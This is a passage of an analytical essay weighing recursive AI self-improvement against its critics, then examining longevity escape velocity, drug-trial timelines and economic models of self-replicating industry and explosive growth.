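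The economic figures fit the normal-technology view better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reported in May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the labour market. American output had grown at about its average rate, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Thompson concluded that AI had so far affected the economy as a normal general-purpose technology would. He disagreed with them about its dangers, because he thinks AI creates risks unknown even to its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI.

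But average growth in 2026 does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. Forecasters who expect one usually think it will start inside AI companies and reach the rest of the economy later, so they too expect ordinary economic figures before it starts.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their view hard to test in another way. In 2025 they told forecasters that the world in 2027 would be much as it was then. With a few weeks to go, that is roughly right about employment and clearly wrong about mathematics, where AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They would not count this against their thesis. They wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because it concerns AI's effects rather than its capabilities. This is consistent, but it means that only economic and social changes can prove them wrong, and by the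 time those appear, an intelligence explosion could already be well under way.

### Can a loop inside a company avoid the delays?

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay and was surprised that it hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement, which he saw as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They answered that they did not see it as central. They think outside obstacles would hold back even an AI that was very good at redesigning itself.

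*Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with the normal-technology view, in which inventors depend on feedback from products, users and organisations. In the second view, slow adoption eventually slows invention too. Waymo's self-driving cars show how this can happen. Their development goes back about 20 years, and engineers learned much of what they needed to know from driving on real roads.

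Improving AI software involves fewer outside delays than building a self-driving car. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers and, if it works, use the improved model at once. It doesn't need a licence or customers to do this, and its staff are some of the keenest users of AI. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, which suggests that adoption there is already very fast. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore a better objection to premise 5, that the gains carry over to other fields, than to premise 4, that self-improving AI can supply the missing research capacity.

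Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is close to doing research without people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes their team's tests, called shadow evaluations, in which an AI agent tackles the central question of a good unpublished paper and the people who wrote the paper grade its work. This avoids the weakness of most tests, which have answers that a computer can check. They published the results in August 2026 under the headline that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though the test covered only two papers. The finding does not contradict Anthropic's 26%, because a company can hand over many well-defined projects long before AI can choose and pursue an open question by itself.

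The debate with Alexander also concerned how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because little about such events is predictable. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the maximum possible skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology. Better data would help human teams as well as AI, and in forecasting, unlike chess, huge amounts of computation help little. A long series of forecasting contests could settle this disagreement.

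A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website pointed out that improvement can go on forever without adding up to much, which both sides might accept. Athletes keep getting faster, for example, but one generation may cut four seconds off the mile and the next only two. The commenter thought AI might well avoid this pattern, but was not persuaded by the project's examples of self-improvement, which included human intelligence and athletics.

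### Science already improves its own tools

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet describes science as a recursively self-improving system, since scientists invent microscopes, computers and statistical methods that make later scientists more productive. By his account, the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers get exponentially faster, yet progress is roughly linear. In his view, physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematicians were not advancing much faster than in 1920. He thinks harder problems, the growing effort of keeping up with colleagues, and longer training cancel out the benefits of better tools, and he expects something similar to happen when AI improves itself.

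Whether progress is linear depends on how one measures it. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, and transistor counts grew exponentially for decades. Mathematics has also stopped fitting a linear pattern, since AI helped solve more famous problems in 2026 than expected.

The comparison between science and AI also has the gap Yudkowsky pointed out in Engelbart's case. A better microscope only makes existing scientists more productive, but once AI does the research, better AI software adds researchers. The steady pace of science so far is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after that.

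Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion by placing the burden of proof on advocates of the singularity hypothesis. As he defines it, the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs many excellent arguments, and that people should consider it unlikely until advocates produce them.

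He mentions a forecast from 1960 as a warning. World population had been growing faster than exponentially, and Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, if the trend continued. The curve had fitted the past well, but growth slowed within decades.

Thorstad also objects to treating computing power as a measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, and he asks what that could mean. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This point is weaker, at least for games, because their performance is measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale.

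Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers argued that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

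The economic models of the loop resolve only some of these doubts. In these models, ideas already get harder to find, as Thorstad acknowledges, and progress can still accelerate if r is greater than 1. Bloom and colleagues' figure of about a third for technology in general is well below that threshold, but most estimates for AI software are much higher. These estimates begin to supply the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for, but they are still far from showing that r would stay above 1 while intelligence grew by many orders of magnitude. His argument is strongest against that claim. It is weaker against a tenfold speed-up that lasts a decade, which could still bring longer lives or abundance forward by many years.

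### Amplifying people instead

If progress depends on researchers, people could try to increase their research capacity without waiting for AI. The simplest way is to find talent the world now wastes. Jones asks how many "new Einsteins" research has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. If r is a third, ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. This large gain would happen only once, because the supply of untapped talent runs out.

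A second way is to raise intelligence itself. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) what parents could gain if a clinic created several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and implanted the one with the most favourable genes. They assumed that the genetic scores of sibling embryos vary with a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The gain is the expected lead of the best embryo over the average one:

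| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

Selecting from more embryos has diminishing returns, since going from 10 to 100 adds only about 7 points. Repeating the selection in each generation works better, because the parents in each round come from the previous round.

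The estimates assume much better genetic prediction than geneticists have achieved. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the data available in 2019 and estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only about 2.5 points. Larger studies could raise that figure.

A modest rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 11.5 points, the proportion would be about 1 in 78, more than nine times as high. But if only one birth in 100 involved selection, the number of such people would rise by only about 8%.

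Shulman and Bostrom also considered a future technique for making eggs and sperm from embryonic cells, which would let a laboratory carry out many rounds of selection within a few years, without anyone being born and growing up between rounds. Each cycle of self-improvement would still take at least 20 years, because the selected people would have to grow up and become researchers before they could invent a better method of selection.

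Brain-computer links would work on adults, but current implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* that a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, less than half the speed of normal conversation. Bostrom doubts that implants would do much for healthy people. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so a faster connection would not help much if the brain can't process the information any faster.

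Emulation would avoid that limit by copying a particular brain into software, neuron by neuron. Engineers could then run the copy faster or make thousands more. The first step is a complete wiring diagram, and Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) published one for an adult fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 600,000 times as many. A diagram alone also doesn't show how each connection behaves. Once an emulation worked, its developers could probably make it more efficient, for example by simplifying the simulated neurons. Thorstad notes that Bostrom himself expects those gains to diminish before long. Because an emulated researcher would be software, improving it would be closer to the AI loop than to research at human pace.

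Groups can become more capable without any change to their members. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is how most human progress has happened, and they expect AI to continue it by giving people better tools. But the figures from Bloom and colleagues already reflect decades of improvement in how researchers work together. Scientists gained email, shared databases, the Internet and larger teams, and each researcher's productivity still fell, though better organisation may have kept it from falling faster.

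The routes differ most in how long one trip round the loop takes:

| What improves | Approximate generation time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 3 months or more | Training the next model |
| Groups | Months to years | Reorganising work and learning new tools |
| People with brain implants | Several years | Developing a device and testing it on patients |
| People through embryo selection | 20–30 years | Growing up and training as scientists |

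If both loops began today, an AI company that took three months per generation could train about 100 successive models before the first selected children finished their studies. Human selection is therefore too slow to keep up with a working AI loop or to cause an intelligence explosion by itself.

If the AI loop fails, 25-year generations would no longer be too slow, because Jones's stagnation would take centuries. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, research effort must grow about 3.8-fold every 25 years to keep economic growth steady. Suppose, crudely, that research depended only on the number of people with an IQ above 145. Embryo selection as good as Shulman and Bostrom's best-of-ten estimate would then provide enough researchers for the first generation, if nearly all parents took part. With the 2.5-point gain that Karavani and colleagues expected, the number would rise only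 about 1.7-fold, and growth would still slow.

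## Longevity

The biological theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). His paper *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) compares ageing to walking off a cliff. A weak jet pack only postpones the landing, but a strong enough one carries the wearer further and further from the ground.

A person's remaining life expectancy is normally almost a year shorter at 66 than at 65. At longevity escape velocity, medical progress during that year makes up for the loss.

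### How fast death rates would have to fall

In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying within the next year doubles roughly every eight years of age. That is a rise of about 9% with each birthday, since 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09. A person's risk therefore stays level only if the death rate at every age falls each year by

1 − 1/1.09 ≈ 8%

De Grey assumed a slightly steeper rise with age and put the threshold at about 10%.

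The table follows a 65-year-old whose risk of dying this year is 1%. The last column expresses the yearly change in risk as an equivalent amount of ageing. If death rates fall by 2% a year, for example, the person's risk grows only as much in a year as it otherwise would in nine months.

| Yearly fall in death rates at each age | Risk of dying at 85 | Ageing per calendar year, measured by risk |
|---|---|---|
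| 0% | 5.7% | 12 months |
| 2% | 3.8% | 9 months |
| 4% | 2.5% | 6 months |
| 8.3% | 1% | None |
| 10% | 0.7% | About 3 months younger |

People would still die at escape velocity. Someone whose risk of death stayed at 1% a year would live another 100 years on average, and someone who got there at 41 and whose risk stayed at about 0.125% a year would live another 800. This explains de Grey's claim that if death rates kept falling by 10% a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. The slightly older person would get the treatments too late to avoid many years of frailty and high risk.

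By the same arithmetic, curing one disease adds little to life expectancy. A drug that halved the risk of death at every age would add about eight years of life, because eight years later the patient's risk would be back where it started. Preventing every death from cancer, which causes roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, would add about three years. To stay at escape velocity, medicine would have to halve all death rates again every eight years.

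### How fast they are falling

*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) examines recent changes in life expectancy in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or 2.7 months a year. If all death rates had fallen by the same percentage, that gain would correspond to a fall of about 2% a year, a quarter of what escape velocity requires.

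Progress also slowed during the period, so the current rate is probably lower. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted the slowdown in 1990. Sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports that the researchers now think at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) reports that average lifespans rose but the maximum stayed the same. More people reach old age and then die within a narrower range of ages. Peter Attia MD's *Lifespan extension* cites this as evidence that people are approaching a biological limit.

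The paper makes an exception for medicine that slows ageing itself, which is what advocates of life extension hope for. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* replies to Olshansky that past trends reflect treatments for the symptoms of ageing, while treatments for its causes have yet to reach many patients. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, since restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin have all extended it. Olshansky's own view is closer to these views than the paper's title suggests. In *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* (2017), he complained that medicine extends life by ever smaller amounts at a very high cost, and argued for attacking ageing instead of separate diseases.

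Slowing ageing is a much better way to lengthen life than lowering death rates. In the simple model above, half of today's 41-year-olds live past 86. If their risk of dying doubled every 16 years from now on instead of every eight, half would live past 115. Doctors would have to cut death rates at every age nearly 13-fold to get the same result. Slower ageing would also lower the threshold for escape velocity from about 8% a year to 4%. So the past trend is weak evidence of what a treatment that slowed ageing could do, though it gives no reason to expect one soon.

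### Kurzweil's dates

In a 2001 essay, Ray Kurzweil expected the annual gain in lifespan to exceed a year within a decade. In 2009 he claimed that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, according to the 2025 critique *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with Amodei's essay. In 2024 he told an audience at South by Southwest that by 2029, diligent people would get back a full year for each year they lived.

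The date has since moved. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from a book published that year, gives it as "by around 2030". In an October 2025 lecture, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, Kurzweil put it at "roughly 2032", again starting with the people who take most care of their health. Starting with this group makes the forecast hard to check, because a small number of very healthy people has few deaths to count and would hardly change national death rates.

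Kurzweil estimates that people already get back about five months of life expectancy for each year they live, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026). That would mean death rates are falling by about 3.5% a year, well above the 2% implied by Olshansky's figures.

In 2004, de Grey wrote that effective rejuvenation therapies for people were at least 25 years away, which meant 2029 at the earliest, and might take 100. He was more optimistic about mice. He thought that with perhaps $100 million a year in funding, researchers had a high probability of tripling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. They had not done so by 2014.

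Kurzweil considers 2032 conceivable because he expects that, by the end of the 2020s, simulations of the body will supply some key evidence on treatments' safety and effectiveness in hours instead of years. He then expects tiny medical robots to largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. The whole forecast depends on AI, but not on AI that designs its own successors. It also requires simulators good enough to replace trials within about three years, because most drugs now entering human trials won't finish them by then.

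### From an idea to an approved drug

Rentosertib shows how much of drug development AI has shortened so far. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, describes it as an AI-designed molecule that blocks the protein TNIK. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK as the target to naming a candidate molecule in early 2021.

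Phase 3, the large trial that usually decides whether a drug gets approved, began more than five years later. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on September 9. Recruiting patients, treating each for a year, analysing the results and getting approval will probably take another three to four years, even if all goes well. The whole project will then have taken about 10 or 11 years. If the discovery stage had taken no time, the project would have been less than 20% faster.

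| Stage | What AI can shorten | What takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Searching data and published research | Laboratory checks that the target matters |
| Designing a molecule | Proposing and ranking candidates | Making them and testing them on cells |
| Animal tests | Planning and analysis | The animals' response; a full lifespan study in mice takes two to three years |
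| Phases 1 and 2 | Choosing doses and patients | Watching for side effects and early benefits |
| Phase 3 | Finding patients, paperwork, analysis | For rentosertib, 52 weeks of treatment per patient |
| Evidence on lifespan | Choosing whom to study and what to measure | Years or decades |

Some of the time in the right-hand column could be shortened. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and measure how fast their lungs lose capacity. That is about seven patients per hospital, so adding hospitals could fill the trial sooner. But each patient needs a year of treatment, because a shorter trial would not show whether the drug slows a decline that takes years.

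AI could also help by raising the share of drugs that succeed, even if trials take just as long. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If choosing better targets raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. Rentosertib can't show whether AI does this, because a single drug provides almost no evidence about a success rate.

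Approval would not make rentosertib a longevity drug either. The trial measures whether patients with one disease keep more of their lung capacity. To claim that a drug slows ageing, researchers would have to show that it makes people live longer.

### How long it takes to prove that people live longer

Researchers can end a survival trial once enough participants have died to tell a real difference from chance. By a standard formula, a trial that splits people equally between a treatment and a placebo needs about 630 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth cut in the risk of death. If the treatment halves the risk, 65 deaths are enough.

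The time until those deaths occur depends on the participants' age. The table assumes 10,000 participants and a treatment that works fully from the first day.

| Effect on the risk of death | Participants aged 73 (2% a year) | Participants aged 41 (0.125% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 20% | About 3 years | About 20 years |
| Halves it | About 5 months | About 5½ years |

Trials therefore produce results much sooner for a powerful treatment than for a weak one, and sooner in old participants than in younger ones. But people might have to start taking a drug that slows the build-up of damage in middle age, and it might show no benefit for years. A trial in 73-year-olds could miss that benefit entirely, and a trial in 41-year-olds would take decades.

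Markers of biological age could avoid this wait. The best-known ones, called ageing clocks, estimate age from chemical marks on DNA that change over a lifetime. If lowering this estimate reliably meant a longer life, a trial could show within a year or two whether a treatment works. Researchers could then try many treatments in the time one survival study takes.

Several clocks predict fairly well who will die sooner, but that doesn't show that improving a clock's reading will extend life. Grey hair also goes with a higher risk of death, and dyeing it doesn't lower that risk. Doctors made this kind of mistake in the 1980s, when they gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs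 as on a placebo.

Ageing clocks also give conflicting results. In CALERIE, a two-year American trial in which healthy adults ate less, one clock showed ageing slowing by 2 to 3%, while two other well-known clocks showed no significant change. Nobody knows yet which was right, because the participants have not lived long enough.

Doctors trust blood pressure as a marker because many trials have shown that drugs which lower it prevent strokes and deaths. An ageing clock would need a similar record, which would take the long survival studies that the clock is supposed to replace. AI could shorten the process by analysing stored blood from old trials that followed their participants for decades. That works only if some of the old treatments changed both ageing and survival, and few of those trials tested treatments aimed at ageing.

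### Reprogramming reaches people

Partial reprogramming is the most direct attempt at rejuvenation now in human trials. In work that won a Nobel Prize in 2012, Shinya Yamanaka used four genes to return mature cells to an embryonic-like state (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). A cell that goes all the way back loses its specialized identity, which would be disastrous inside an organ. Partial reprogramming uses three of the four genes and aims to stop early, so that an old nerve cell behaves like a young one but remains a nerve cell.

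In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators reported that the three genes restored vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, then developed the method into a treatment called ER-100. American regulators cleared it for human trials in January 2026, according to Life Biosciences (2026), and the first patient received it by June.

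*World-first* (Ledford, 2026) describes a treatment in which a harmless virus carries the genes into cells at the back of the eye, where they stay switched off until the patient takes a common antibiotic. If something goes wrong, the patient can stop taking the antibiotic. The main fear is that reprogramming will make some cells cancerous. The eye is a sensible first organ because damage there is less likely to kill the patient.

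The first results, released in October, covered three people with glaucoma who had received the lowest dose in one eye. After 56 days, two showed signs of a wider field of vision and none had reported a serious side effect, according to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). With only three patients, the improvement could be chance. Patients were due to take the antibiotic for eight weeks, so the results also don't show whether the benefit lasts once the genes are off again.

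The trial will include at most 18 people. Its organisers will follow them for up to five years, according to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*. The registry entry copied by Tundra Space lists March 2032 as the completion date. This first safety trial, in a single organ, is due to end in the year Kurzweil now predicts for escape velocity. Life Biosciences could start larger trials before then, but its chief scientist told Ledford that the company is not currently working on rejuvenating the whole body.

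Some biologists doubt that anyone could hold back ageing safely. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks and co-authors write that the body's parts depend on one another so closely that holding back ageing without serious side effects would be exceedingly hard. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, welcomes the eye treatment but told Ledford that whether the treated cells are truly younger is a bigger question. He also worries that a disaster in such a heavily promoted trial would set back the whole field.

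### What self-improving AI would add

Optimists think AI will make this timetable obsolete. In FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz describes how AI and rapidly improving treatments could help more people reach escape velocity. Amodei estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and thinks this progress might include doubling human lifespans to about 150. He argues this would be in line with the last century, when life expectancy nearly doubled. But he concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, which medicine can't repeat. In the simple model, death rates would have to fall more than 600-fold to add 75 years. Amodei's figure therefore depends on slowing or reversing ageing, where there is no past trend to extrapolate from.

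Copies of an AI that never improved could search for targets, design molecules and plan trials for thousands of treatments at once, until they ran short of laboratories and volunteers. Self-improving AI would face the same shortage, so it would have little advantage over the copies for most of the work in the table of stages.

Smarter AI would help by finding treatments that the copies could not. A researcher who understood ageing well enough to halve the risk of death, rather than cut it by a fifth, could prove the treatment in 41-year-olds in 5½ years instead of 20. Smarter AI might also build simulators reliable enough to replace some trials, though someone would first have to check them against patients. The biologists who think the human body limits the speed of progress are therefore right about how long it takes to prove any given treatment, but less clearly right about how good treatments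 can be.

Long life may still be possible without self-improving AI. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Human researchers discovered this and developed partial reprogramming without such AI. Self-improving AI could be the largest single cause of further progress, but human research alone might still achieve long life later.

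For a particular person, however, later can mean never. Imagine that a treatment that stops ageing needs another 50 years of research at today's pace, and that AI cuts this to 10. At today's death rates, the chances of still being alive when it arrives are:

| Age today | Treatment arrives in 10 years | Treatment arrives in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 98% | 34% |
| 65 | 85% | Almost none |

The first treatment matters most, because it gives people time to wait for the next. De Grey calculated that therapies that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give their first users about 20 more years. A second generation would have to arrive within those 20 years, which research at human pace might manage. Developing it would also be harder, because nobody has lived beyond 122, and doctors can't study what goes wrong in a human body at 140 until someone reaches that age.

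Longer life also depends on who gets the treatment. The richest Americans already live a dozen years longer than the poorest, according to The New Yorker. They do so without any treatment for ageing, and the longest-lived populations would need more than 50 years to gain as much at their average pace since 1990. Kurzweil responds to the worry about unequal access by pointing out that mobile phones were once for the wealthy too, and billions of people now own one. The comparison is fair for a cheap pill, but less so for an injection of engineered viruses into every organ.

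## Post-scarcity

Tap water in a rich country is close to post-scarcity. It costs something, but hardly anyone drinks less of it because of the price. In a post-scarcity economy, most material goods would be like this, including food, clothes, furniture and the materials for a house. Their prices would have to be low relative to incomes, but wouldn't have to be zero.

Some things would stay scarce however much factories produced. Robots could build a house for every family that wanted one, but not all on the same stretch of coast. A parent has limited time for a child, and a famous singer can give only so many concerts. Status is scarce by definition, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them. If manufactured goods became almost free, people would probably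 spend the savings bidding against one another for such things, and rents in popular places might rise.

The level of consumption that people consider ordinary also rises over time. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within 100 years living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times as high and people would work about 15 hours a week. Keynes was roughly right about living standards, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that long, partly because they want things that few people had in 1930. A forecast of abundance therefore needs a fixed target. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the living standard of a wealthy American as the target and estimates that raising everyone in the world to it would take more than ten times today's physical output.

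### Machines that make machines

Abundance has its own feedback loop, which doesn't require machines to get any smarter. Today, a builder who buys a second bulldozer also needs a second driver, so extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If machines could do the driving and all the other work, output could go toward more machines, which would produce more output.

Trammell and Korinek write the simplest case as

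Y = AK + BL

Y is yearly output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A is how many new machines one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces, measured in the same units. As the machines multiply, the workers' part becomes negligible and output is simply proportional to capital. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at the rate

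sA − d

The stock of factories and robots would grow about 1,000-fold (2¹⁰) in ten years if it could copy itself in a year (A = 1), its owners reinvested everything and nothing wore out. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so it expands by about a third in ten years and doubles in about 23.

Consumption and wear slow the loop down a great deal. With the same machines, but with a tenth of them wearing out each year:

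| Share of output that owners reinvest | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 months | 610-fold |
| 50% | 2 years | 29-fold |
| 20% | 7 years | 2.6-fold |

The last row is close to how people behave today. By Binder's estimate, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Americans have little reason to invest more as long as nobody is available to run the extra machines.

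Trammell and Korinek also consider machines that can build more machines but are poor at much of the work consumers want, such as nursing. In one version, if machines have a weight of one-third in producing consumer goods and services, consumption rises only with the cube root of the number of machines. Doubling consumption then requires eight times as many machines, and raising it tenfold requires 1,000 times as many. If the number of machines doubles every year, the tenfold rise still takes only ten years.

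### How fast real industries could copy themselves

A factory cannot build a copy of itself without other industries. A steelworks needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the industries that supply them need steel. The American government records these purchases in input-output tables. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, to estimate how fast the whole network could grow if robots and computer chips replaced its workers. The estimate uses a method John von Neumann developed for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

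The answer was a doubling about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time needed to build factories. Binder assumed AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology and no recursive self-improvement. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output. They may also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

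Growth at that speed would require the owners to reinvest all output, leaving nothing for people to consume. If they reinvested half, Binder estimates that output would double every 20 months. Consumption would fall at first, because people would receive half of output instead of today's four-fifths. It would return to its present level after 14 months and reach ten times that level in a little under seven years.

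The seven years would begin only once robots ran the whole economy. Binder modelled the transition separately and found that total production would take several years to double, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and could cause shortages. More people might work in factories than before.

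Binder's calculation is better evidence about how fast the loop would run than about whether robots can close it. The tables record what each industry buys, but not whether a robot could do every job in it. They also describe factories designed for human workers. Engineers could redesign those factories for machines, so the calculation probably underestimates the loop's speed.

### Stages and growth modes

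Davidson and Rose Hadshar looked further ahead in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robot factories replace the workers and copy themselves about once a year, the same figure Binder later reached from the tables. Finally, machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. This technology, called molecular manufacturing, is much more speculative than robots.

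In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Part of the reason is that machines can make more machines. A second identical factory produces as much as the first, while a copy of a program doesn't make the program better, so software needs a new idea for every gain. However, making more of the same machine is replication rather than improvement, and it would work without any new ideas.

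Robin Hanson argues from history that economic growth could accelerate suddenly. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each was about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a fourth period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. The doubling times that Hutter reports imply that the two accelerations were about 280-fold and 60-fold. Another acceleration in that range would shorten the doubling time to between 20 and 90 days.

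Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and estimates of prehistoric hunters' output are mostly guesswork. But the figures are still evidence against assuming that growth must stay at today's rate.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy that might bring about the next acceleration, in which the workers are emulations of human brains. Because an owner can copy a trained worker in moments, the workforce grows as fast as factories can build computers. Hanson expects output to double every month or so, even though the workers are no smarter than the people whose brains were scanned. Competition among copies would push wages down almost to the cost of running one. If emulations count as people, most of the population would earn barely enough to exist, even though the economy would be the most productive in history. Abundance therefore requires output to grow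 faster than the population, which doesn't happen in Hanson's economy.

Economists usually define explosive growth less dramatically. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define it as growth about ten times as fast as today's. They note that standard growth models consistently predict it if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks, mainly because investment can increase the number of AI workers but not the number of people. In 2021, Davidson had set the threshold at 30% a year and tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century, given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, such as regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

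| Economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World economy today | About 23 years |
| Growth of 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Binder's automated economy, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder's automated economy, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| A fourth growth mode, from Hanson's pattern | 20 to 90 days |

### When research joins the loop

A growing economy can also pay for more research, which improves its machines. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, this economic loop adds to a technological one, in which discoveries in one field help research in others. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

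A simpler model from Trammell and Korinek shows how much the economic loop can help. Let output be A × K^α, where A is now the level of technology and α is the weight of machines in production. Machines accumulate along with output, so each time technology doubles, their number eventually rises by a factor of

2^(1/(1−α))

At α = 1/3, roughly today's value, that is 2.8. At α = 2/3 it is 8. If machines do all the research, that is exactly enough for the next doubling of technology by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, where r is about a third. In general the threshold for acceleration falls from r > 1 to

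r > 1 − α

An r of one-third is far too low for research to accelerate by itself, but it is high enough for the economy as a whole to accelerate once the weight of machines in production passes two-thirds. So this acceleration could happen even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have in the past.

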